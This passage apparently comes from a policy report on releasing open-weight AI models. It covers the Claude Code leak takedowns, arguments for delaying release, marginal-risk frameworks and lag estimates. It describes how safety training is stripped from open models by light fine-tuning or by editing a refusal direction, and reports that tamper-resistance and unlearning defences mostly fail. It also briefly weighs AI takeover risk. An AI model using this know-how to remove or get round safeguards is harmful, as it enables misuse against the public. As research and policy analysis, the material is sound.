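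Anthropic withdrew the faulty version, which stopped new downloads from the official source. It then sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that encourages hosting sites to remove material when a copyright owner complains, without waiting for a court order.

Under a policy announced in GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), a copyright owner must investigate and report each fork, which is a linked copy of a repository. Owners therefore have to find copies before GitHub will disable them. GitHub can make an exception for large networks of forks. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), GitHub disabled one entire network of about 8,100 repositories because it had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic claimed that most of the forks infringed as much as the original did.

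Many of those repositories contained nothing from the leak and were copies of a different repository that Anthropic itself had made public. One developer's copy differed from the public repository only by an edit to a skill. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not intended to affect them. Within hours Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, which allowed GitHub to restore the rest (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). The final request covered only about 1% of what GitHub had disabled, so 8,100 is a poor measure of how many copies of the leaked code there were.

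Such overreach isn't limited to AI companies. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* reports that in November 2026 a notice about four files of a tool for computer games affected more than 100,000 repositories. A site can speed up takedowns by disabling whole networks, but this disables more innocent projects, while checking each copy separately leaves some copies up for longer.

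Even the broad notice did not remove the most popular version of the leaked program. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, had used OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to rewrite the program's core from TypeScript to Python overnight. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The rewrite, Claw-Code, received 100,000 stars and was still online at the end of April.

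Claw-Code's legal status is unclear. Programmers have long recreated software through clean-room development, in which one team studies the original and writes a description of what it does, and a second team that has not seen the code builds a new version from the description. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* discusses whether a rewrite by an AI system achieves the same separation or produces a derivative work, which would need the original owner's permission. Jenkins leans towards calling Claw-Code derivative, but also doubts how far copyright protects the original, since Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it. No court had settled either question when she wrote.

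The stray copies also created a malware risk. Trend Micro found that within 24 hours attackers were spreading malware through fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories, using disposable accounts to return after each takedown. Anthropic could correct its own package, but it could not correct or vouch for what people downloaded elsewhere.

Developers of open models would usually have a weaker case for having copies removed. Anthropic could send its notice because it had never allowed anyone to copy the code. A developer that publishes software or weights under a permissive licence has already given that permission, so it has little basis for calling the copies an infringement. The OpenClaw project, for example, could not use copyright to remove an old version that someone had lawfully republished under the MIT licence, though a hosting site could still remove it under its own rules.

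Developers can rewrite code in another programming language to get round a takedown notice. They can't translate weights this way, but further training, merging and compression all produce new files, and distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without copying its weights.

### What is left after 99% of the copies are gone

Suppose a developer finds 1,000 public copies of a model and persuades hosting sites to remove 99% of them. Ten copies remain, and even one would be enough for the model to spread again, because digital files can be copied without loss. If the number of copies doubled every week, there would be 1,280 after seven weeks.

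The developer is unlikely to succeed in removing every copy. If there are 1,000 copies and each takedown has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of removing them all is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. For even a 50% chance of removing them all, each takedown would need a success rate of about 99.93%.

In practice, takedowns are not independent of one another, because a site that agrees to remove a model may delete hundreds of copies at once, while one that refuses will keep its copies no matter how many notices it receives. The calculation also counts only copies that the developer can find, which leaves out those on laptops, private servers and backup drives.

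Whether removing 99% of a model's copies is a failure depends on the purpose of the removal. Someone determined to find the model can probably manage with ten copies about as well as with a thousand, but a person who has only heard of it, and would have tried it if it had been the first search result, may not bother.

### Friction and obsolescence

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, describes the access a release creates as permanent and widely distributed. Developers can do very little to make that access less permanent, but they can sometimes limit its spread by making copies harder to find and use. On 1 April, a day after the Claude Code leak, PiunikaWeb reported that the directly leaked files had become harder to find.

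The 10a Labs study also contains some evidence that convenience affects use. About 43% of the applications it found mentioned one popular registry in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, as that registry matured and several months before automation increased the supply of models. 10a Labs infers that use depends more on how easy a model is to install than on how many models exist. The timing is consistent with this, but growing interest in AI programming over the same period may explain part of the increase.

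If the inference is right, removing a model from a major registry would do more than deleting its original upload, and acting against the three accounts that made more than half of the compressed copies might too. The effect might not last, because much of these accounts' work is automated and others could take it over. The accounts and registries also handle ordinary models, so restricting them would inconvenience many people who have no interest in removing safety training.

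Hardware is a second obstacle, because most people who want to run a model as large as GLM-5.3 depend on a company that can close their account. But that company may not know which model a customer has loaded on a rented server, and a well-funded group can buy its own hardware. Hardware is much less of an obstacle for small models. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the repositories contained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on many personal computers. A developer therefore has a somewhat better chance of containing the largest models, which are generally more capable and so more worrying, than the small ones, which are the easiest to copy.

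Old models also become less useful relative to newer ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year. At that pace, people who want the most capable open model will probably replace any given release within a year or two. WizardLM 2 is presumably still on many hard drives, but that matters much less now than it did in April 2024.

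Obsolescence reduces the need to recall a particular file, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. If attackers abandon an old open model because a stronger one is available, they have become more capable. The old model also keeps its abilities, so if it could write a working attack on a particular piece of software in 2026, it will still be able to in 2028. By then the attack will work only against people who haven't fixed the flaw. For cyberattacks, an old release therefore becomes safer mainly as defenders improve. This is less reassuring for dangers that no software update can fix, such as help with making a biological weapon.

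## Does irreversibility mean a developer should hold back?

A developer can't recall weights once it has published them, so it has to deal with any doubts about a model beforehand. Many people conclude that developers should be slow to publish. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
2. When a developer releases a model, it knows only some of the model's dangers.
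3. A developer that holds a model back can still release it later.
4. So a developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous should wait.

The argument for holding back can apply even if the model is probably safe, because a developer can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release. Economists make similar arguments about damming rivers or felling old forests, and call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

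### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for any model that people want enough to copy, although takedowns can put off some casual users.

Developers can partly test the second premise by attacking their own models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained them as an attacker might and evaluated the results. But a developer can test only for dangers it has thought of, and a few months of testing by one company is little compared with years of use by everyone who downloads the model.

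Two past releases give the third premise some support, because each developer waited while it could still decide either way, then published the weights. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

But a delay is also partly irreversible, because people who could have used the model never get that time back. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that open models support education and competition, and help start-ups that can't afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices. They were writing against a ban, and much of their evidence comes from open-source software such as Linux, but a delay would cause some of the same losses while it lasted. The weights may also leak in the meantime, as LLaMA's did.

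It is also unclear how much a developer learns by waiting. A developer that offers the model as a hosted service can see what customers try to do under its filters, but not what people would do if they could retrain the model and run it unobserved, which is the danger a release creates.

### The value of waiting, in numbers

Whether irreversibility means a developer should hold back depends on how much is lost by waiting and how much the developer learns. Suppose openness is worth 10 units a year to society for five years, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it does total harm L. If the developer waits one year, it learns for certain whether the model is dangerous.

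Releasing now yields 50 − 0.1L. If the developer waits, the model has a 90% chance of proving safe, in which case society gets the remaining four years of benefit. Otherwise the developer never releases it, so waiting yields 0.9 × 40 = 36. Never releasing yields 0.

If L is 300, releasing now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 36. A developer that compared only immediate release with permanent secrecy would release, even though waiting is better. It would make the same mistake for any L between 140 and 500. Below 140, releasing at once is best. Above 500, releasing now is worse than never releasing, but waiting is still best.

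By waiting, the developer gives up the first year's benefit of 10 and has a 10% chance of also giving up the remaining 40, for an expected loss of 14. It avoids an expected harm of 0.1L, which equals 14 when L is 140, so the lower threshold is 140.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that an equally capable open model is already public, in which case this release would add neither benefit nor harm. Every figure shrinks to a fifth, so with L at 300 releasing now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7.2. Waiting is still better, so a developer can't justify immediate release just by pointing out that something similar is probably available. But the advantage of waiting has fallen from 16 to 3.2, and a fairly small drawback of waiting that the example leaves out, such as losing users to a rival, could cancel it.

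Other changes reverse the ranking. The table keeps L at 300 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 36 |
| Attackers have an equal model with probability 0.8, but ordinary users don't | 44 | 36 |
| The year exposes a dangerous model only one time in four | 20 | 16.5 |
| Openness is worth 30 in the first year and 5 in each of the other four | 20 | 18 |

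If attackers probably have an equal model already, a delay mostly withholds the model from people who would use it well. If a year's delay is unlikely to expose the danger, the developer often gives up a year's benefit and then releases a dangerous model anyway. If L is 300, waiting is worthwhile only if the year has at least a 38% chance of exposing a dangerous model. The last row may be the most realistic, because newer open models quickly replace old ones, so much of a release's value comes early.

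A shorter wait can also be better than a long one. If three months were enough to expose the danger, waiting would be worth 42.75 and would beat immediate release for any L above 72.5. Nobody knows L for a real model, even roughly, so the example is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for settling a particular case.

### The unilateralist's curse

The example has only one developer, but anyone with a comparable model can release theirs. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone. If each party acts on its own judgement, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of them approves it, and the most optimistic judgement is usually too optimistic.

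Suppose each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful release safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten developers and a 5% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

This can happen even if no developer is greedy or careless. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone wants what is best for society and is as likely to be too cautious as too bold. An overly cautious developer does little damage when another will release a good model anyway, but it takes only one overly bold developer to release a bad model. The problem is worse when the action is irreversible. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not.

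They suggest several remedies. The parties can pool their evidence before deciding, or defer to a majority vote or an existing institution. If the parties can't communicate, each can demand a larger margin of expected benefit before acting, and that margin should grow with their number.

The curse is a better reason for developers to agree on a common rule than for any one of them to hold back alone. If one of the ten developers released nothing, the chance of a harmful release would fall only from 40% to 37%. To cut the group's risk to 5%, each of the ten would have to cut its own chance of error to about 0.5%.

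A rule can also be too strict. If a release needed approval from all ten independent reviewers, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good model, they would block about 40% of good releases. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse.

The 40% figure is probably too high for real developers, because their errors aren't independent. They read the same research and run similar tests. If they all made the same mistakes, the group's risk would be 5%, the same as one developer's. Commercial pressure could push the figure back up, since a company may release a model it would reject if it considered only the public good.

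Another objection is that many people now admire dissidents who acted against the judgement of their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* supports this objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. Neither reply shows whether AI developers currently defer too much or too little, though competition between them makes excessive deference seem unlikely.

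### Marginal risk

The main reply to the argument for waiting is that it exaggerates how much a single release changes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept that releases are irreversible but argue that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that from closed models, web searches and older software.

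Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing whether open models add to a risk. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The analyst then establishes how large the risk would be without open models and what defences already exist. The last three steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, they found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show an added risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

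The method gives different answers for different dangers. It rates the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people as considerable, because people can retrain open image models to depict a particular person and share the retrained models with others who have no technical skill. It rates the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding at it with open models.

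That second judgement dates from February 2024 and needs to be reassessed. It was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model never refused on ten tasks that involved developing exploits.

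Marginal risk can also mislead if every developer compares its model with the latest one already public, because each model may add only a little danger while the total keeps rising. The first open model to cross a dangerous threshold adds much more risk than the tenth, so the case for waiting applies mainly to developers of the most capable models. Restricting Anthropic's Mythos, for example, still withheld some capability by one measure, although Uren (2026) suggested in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made the restriction largely pointless. In CAISI's tests on an exploit-development benchmark, Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available goals, while the open model GLM-5.2 captured 21%.

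The added danger also depends on who gains access. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and the many scattered people who defend software. A state agency that can't get one model may steal it, copy its abilities by distillation or use a foreign equivalent, but a small defender usually can't do any of these. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers need just over a year on average to find a substitute, and defenders need about 17 months. After one year of restriction, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so an immediate release would help defenders more. But most opportunistic attackers would also still lack one, and release would give them nearly the full capability at once.

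Commey then compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with default safeguards comes out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, permanent controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them. These percentages are not probabilities, and none of the inputs is estimated from data. The results still suggest that a general preference for either openness or secrecy is hard to defend without evidence about particular attackers and defenders.

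Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete method for deciding on a release. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of holding back, or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. The second premise of the argument for waiting is largely about those unforeseen dangers.

### Abilities that arrive after release

A marginal-risk assessment made around the release date can become outdated even though the released weights never change, because people learn to get more out of them through further training, better prompts and better agent software.

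Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024. By February 2025, researchers had published a set of only about 1,000 worked examples that could cheaply teach an existing model to reason through problems at length. Anyone with a copy of the Llama model could then try to add this ability, which its original testers had no practical way to measure.

Smaller changes can matter too. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a short prompt from the developer that specified how to lay out an answer. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking skill for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It says its tests probably understate open models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A criminal group with one goal and several months might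 make that effort.

Newer open models usually benefit from the same techniques and have better weights to start with, so an old release is seldom the most dangerous one available. That would change if developers agreed to stop releasing models above some level of ability. The last models released below that limit would stay in circulation, and developers would keep improving them until they might eventually exceed it. Anyone setting such a limit should therefore put it some way below the level they are worried about.

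Later gains strengthen the second premise but also make a short wait less useful. A year of private testing can't show what a model will do with a technique invented in the third year. If these gains are the main worry, a developer would need to hold back for much longer or leave a large safety margin.

### Greenblatt's cost-benefit case

A developer could also expect a release to cause great harm and still favour it, if openness reduced a larger danger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers this possibility for open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong.

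Greenblatt estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had the ability. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires either a chance above 0.3% or some much worse pandemics. He describes the estimate as quite uncertain.

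He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that publishing the weights, rather than only offering the same model as a service, adds ordinary benefits that large. If nothing else were at stake, he would consider the release harmful.

But Greenblatt also thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans. With open weights, safety researchers outside the companies can retrain a model however they like, study versions that never refuse, and examine its internal computations. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these effects probably reduce the risk of takeover enough to outweigh the deaths.

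The reduction needn't be large. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Preventing one in 16,000 of those deaths would offset a year's toll of 100,000. But if open models increased the risk of takeover by an equally tiny amount, releasing them would add to that toll instead of offsetting it. One way this might happen, which Greenblatt mentions, is that open models help outside researchers build more capable AI. He thinks the net effect is still good but does not fully justify this in the post. His conclusion therefore depends on whether a very small effect, which nobody has measured, is positive or negative.

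His advice is more cautious than the calculation might suggest. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and would not campaign for release. He only thinks people mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against it at this level of ability. He would probably consider open release harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or could copy and sustain themselves without human help.

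The research benefit is disputed. One commenter found little sign that safety researchers used the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, and said they mostly chose smaller ones with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If that is typical, developers could publish small models, hold back the largest and keep most of the benefit. Another commenter replied that researchers do use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and will probably move to larger ones. Greenblatt himself says open weights would matter much less if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. A company can withdraw such access later, so granting it would provide some of the benefit without an irreversible step.

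### How far open models are behind

Withholding a model's weights delays open access to its capabilities until somebody publishes an equally capable open model. Evaluators estimate this delay by matching a new open model with a closed one that performs about as well and comparing their release dates.

CAISI and AISI both did this for GLM-5.2. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks general ability and hacking skill separately in *Open-weight models*. *SoK* (2026), a November survey of AI systems that find and fix software flaws, instead counts from the first system of any kind to reach a given level.

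| Evaluator | What it measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking skill | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skill | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
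| *SoK* | Finding and confirming software flaws | First open models to reach the level | At most 10 to 14 months |

The last row is less of an outlier than it looks. According to *SoK*, publicly available systems took up to 7 to 9 months to match the first system, which may have been private to a laboratory. Open models then took roughly another 3 to 5 months.

The lag has generally shrunk, though not steadily. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking. On Epoch AI's measures of general ability, the average lag was about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026.

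A single figure also leaves out large differences between tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of difficult science questions and Mythos Preview scored 93%. On an unpublished test of translating programs into other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Developers can't train a model on test questions they haven't seen, so the unpublished test may give a better idea of the gap. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on this test CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

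The next large open release, Kimi K3, did not close the gap either. Aspen Digital reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested it and found it better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but significantly worse than the newest closed models. Few people can run it themselves, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

### What a lead of months can buy

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

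Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model or an equal one becomes public. With Commey's illustrative rates, the defender needs about five months on average, and has a 50% chance of finishing in time with a four-month lead and a 63% chance with a seven-month lead. If the defender needs two years on average, the chances fall to 13% and 20%. The same lead can therefore help a large software company much more than a hospital with old equipment.

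One critic of open release points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues in the same article that a defence that stops one attack can fend off millions more. That is plausible for organisations that install the defence. But even a quick software company needs time to get its fixes to users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before the updates reached users.

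A lag of months is probably too short to prepare for biological dangers. Greenblatt thinks better screening of synthetic DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from amateurs at the level he discusses. Governments would have to require this and many suppliers would have to adopt it, which could easily take longer than the lag.

The lag also limits how long one developer can usefully wait. The numerical example used a one-year wait, but at the 2026 pace an open equivalent of the best closed model would probably appear before the year was over. The company with that closed model can't extend its lead by keeping its weights private for longer unless the developers of the leading open models wait too.

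## How safety training is removed from released models, and what resists removal

Safety training is the only safeguard on a hosted model that is released with the weights. Anyone who has the weights can try to remove it, in private and for as long as they like. Many people have succeeded, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted thousands of models with their safety training removed on a single site. Researchers have tried to develop protection that is harder to remove, with mixed results.

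### Why refusals come off

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text on subjects that include chemistry, programming and fraud. The developer then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples to make it a usable assistant and teach it to refuse harmful requests. This later training changes the model's responses far more than its knowledge, so when a model refuses to explain how a poison works, the explanation is usually still in the weights.

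Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), described the effect of safety training as a minimal "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact. Removing a model's refusals therefore doesn't require teaching it anything dangerous, only undoing a small change, either by training the model a little further or by editing its weights directly. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), Yang and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that a little further training was enough. In 2024, it adds, Arditi and colleagues traced refusals to one pattern in a model's internal activity, which an edit can suppress without any training.

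In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well safety training resists removal in 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tampered with each model in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each, and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar scores, so larger models are probably no safer. Even harmless further training raised the scores somewhat, so a company adapting a model to its own documents may weaken the refusals by accident.

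The 90% condition matters because an attack that makes a model refuse less can also make it less capable. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition, the most harmful-looking version of one model scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. That version would rarely refuse, but most of its answers would be wrong.

### How willing modified models are, and how useful

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, drew on 8,608 repositories of models whose safety behaviour people had altered. He tested 20 representative models on requests for material such as election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways around regulations. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and unmodified ones with 19.2%. Modified models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion. More than half of the modified models he identified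 came in a format designed for consumer hardware, so people could run many of them in a fully local agent.

Lin and colleagues had trouble finding such models because Hugging Face held over 700,000 language models, many with incomplete descriptions. They collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and traced the older models and training data each one came from. A model is probably unrestricted if it was built from an unrestricted model or trained on data with the refusals removed. A classifier used these relationships to label 11,598 models as unrestricted. This total is a poor measure of how many models had their safety training removed, because some never had any. The most popular, with about 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model that its developer released without safety training.

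Lin and colleagues checked the classifier by sending 55 harmful requests, five from each of 11 categories, to 84 of the unrestricted models and 22 restricted ones. The unrestricted models answered 69% of the requests without refusing, and the restricted models answered 23%. The unrestricted models answered 89% of the malware requests but 40% of those for adult content.

These percentages don't measure whether the answers would have worked. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock phrases of refusal, so even nonsense could count. They also had two AI models rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the unrestricted models averaged just above 4. That average rules out a lot of nonsense, but the raters read malware without running it, so they couldn't tell whether it worked. Sokhansanj's figures are also compliance rates and have much the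 same limitation.

Older evidence suggests that a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests can still be bad at carrying them out. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that two unrestricted open models were worse than two of OpenAI's older models at writing malicious code and phishing emails. Open models have improved greatly since then, and removing the refusals from a capable model usually leaves it capable, so unrestricted models are probably better at these tasks now.

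Lin and colleagues also looked for unrestricted models in use, and confirmed that 52 web applications ran on them. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users, some of whom had created prompts involving child sexual abuse. Nearly half of the applications broke the licence of a model they used.

Lin and colleagues examined 229 programs on GitHub that used the models and judged only 14 malicious, or about 6%, compared with 25% in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling. On three underground forums they found 32 relevant listings, some of which taught readers to build their own criminal assistant from free models. Sexual content is therefore the best-documented abuse. But they could only find what people advertised or published, and a careful criminal would presumably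 run a local model without telling anyone.

### Training a model to resist tampering

If refusals are easy to remove because they are shallow, a developer can try to make them deeper. Some methods simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to stay safe under them. Others disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful material, so that it produces nothing useful even if it no longer refuses. Researchers who proposed these methods have often reported that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step adjusts the weights once. But according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

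Hossain and colleagues tested seven such methods on three 8-billion-parameter models, again searching for the most damaging settings. Four of the methods barely changed the average harm score after an attack. Two others cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, yet the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harm. The seventh lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A model protected by that method's inventors did slightly better, lowering the worst-case harm score by 0.12. But its knowledge score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model, so most users would have no reason to choose it.

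The defences can do more against a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training examples harmful, one carefully adjusted defence cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. That might help a company that hasn't noticed a few bad examples in its training data, but it wouldn't do much against somebody trying to remove the refusals.

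A more ambitious approach, unlearning, tries to delete the dangerous ability from a finished model, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains little. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested existing methods on harmless stand-ins, including geography and the programming language Perl. No method both kept the deleted ability from returning under attack and left related skills undamaged.

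Some of the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. After the deepest edits, the models were much worse at completing geographical facts, but their answers to yes-or-no questions about each candidate still indicated the correct one every time. In the Perl experiments, Proud and Fram produced five models that had lost much of the skill, while their success rates in two other programming languages, Python and Bash, fell by less than 10 percentage points. After training on eight examples, all five regained at least half of what they had lost.

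They also found that protection against one attack didn't carry over to another. They trained some models to keep refusing even if someone edited the weights, and under that attack the models still refused at least 89% of the time. But further training removed the refusals within eight steps, the smallest number they measured.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before the model can learn from it. If a model never reads about a dangerous subject, an attacker can't recover the knowledge with a small edit and has to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They studied biology that overlaps with weapons research, and measured the models' knowledge of it with questions that are fairly harmless in themselves.

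The researchers flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect ones. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the final phase of training to restore flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on the kind of text they had filtered out, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (a token averages about three-quarters of an English word). The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't bring the dangerous knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the other defences. The filtered models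 did no worse than unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

The attack needed little computing power, about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect the training data to be harder to obtain. The public collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to create, and assembling genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise. This is a serious obstacle for an amateur, though much less of one for a state laboratory.

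Later work has made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

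The figure of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned, not how much more effort an attacker needs to teach it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured that effort by counting how much medical text it took to make a filtered model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. With filtering alone, a model of about 1 billion parameters caught up after only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

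Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. The table compares this with other methods at the same model size. The last two columns show how much each method raised the model's loss on test questions. A higher loss means the model gives the correct answers a lower probability.

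| Method | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) | Added loss in medicine | Added loss in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 230,000 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 150,000 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2,090,000 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression made the filtering about 20 times harder to undo and did relatively little damage to biology, the nearest subject. But 2 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. The unlearning row also shows that testing an unaltered model can be misleading, because the unlearned model scored lowest on medicine but was nearly the easiest to restore.

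A novel's worth of text undid filtering in this experiment, while 305 million tokens failed to do so in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of success. A model can probably relearn to predict medical prose much sooner than it can learn to answer specialist questions. Neither number is a reliable estimate of what it would take to restore a real weapons capability.

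Filtering out only part of the training data on a hazardous subject may have almost no effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, the pair of open models it published in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the larger model with an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found no clear difference in biology.

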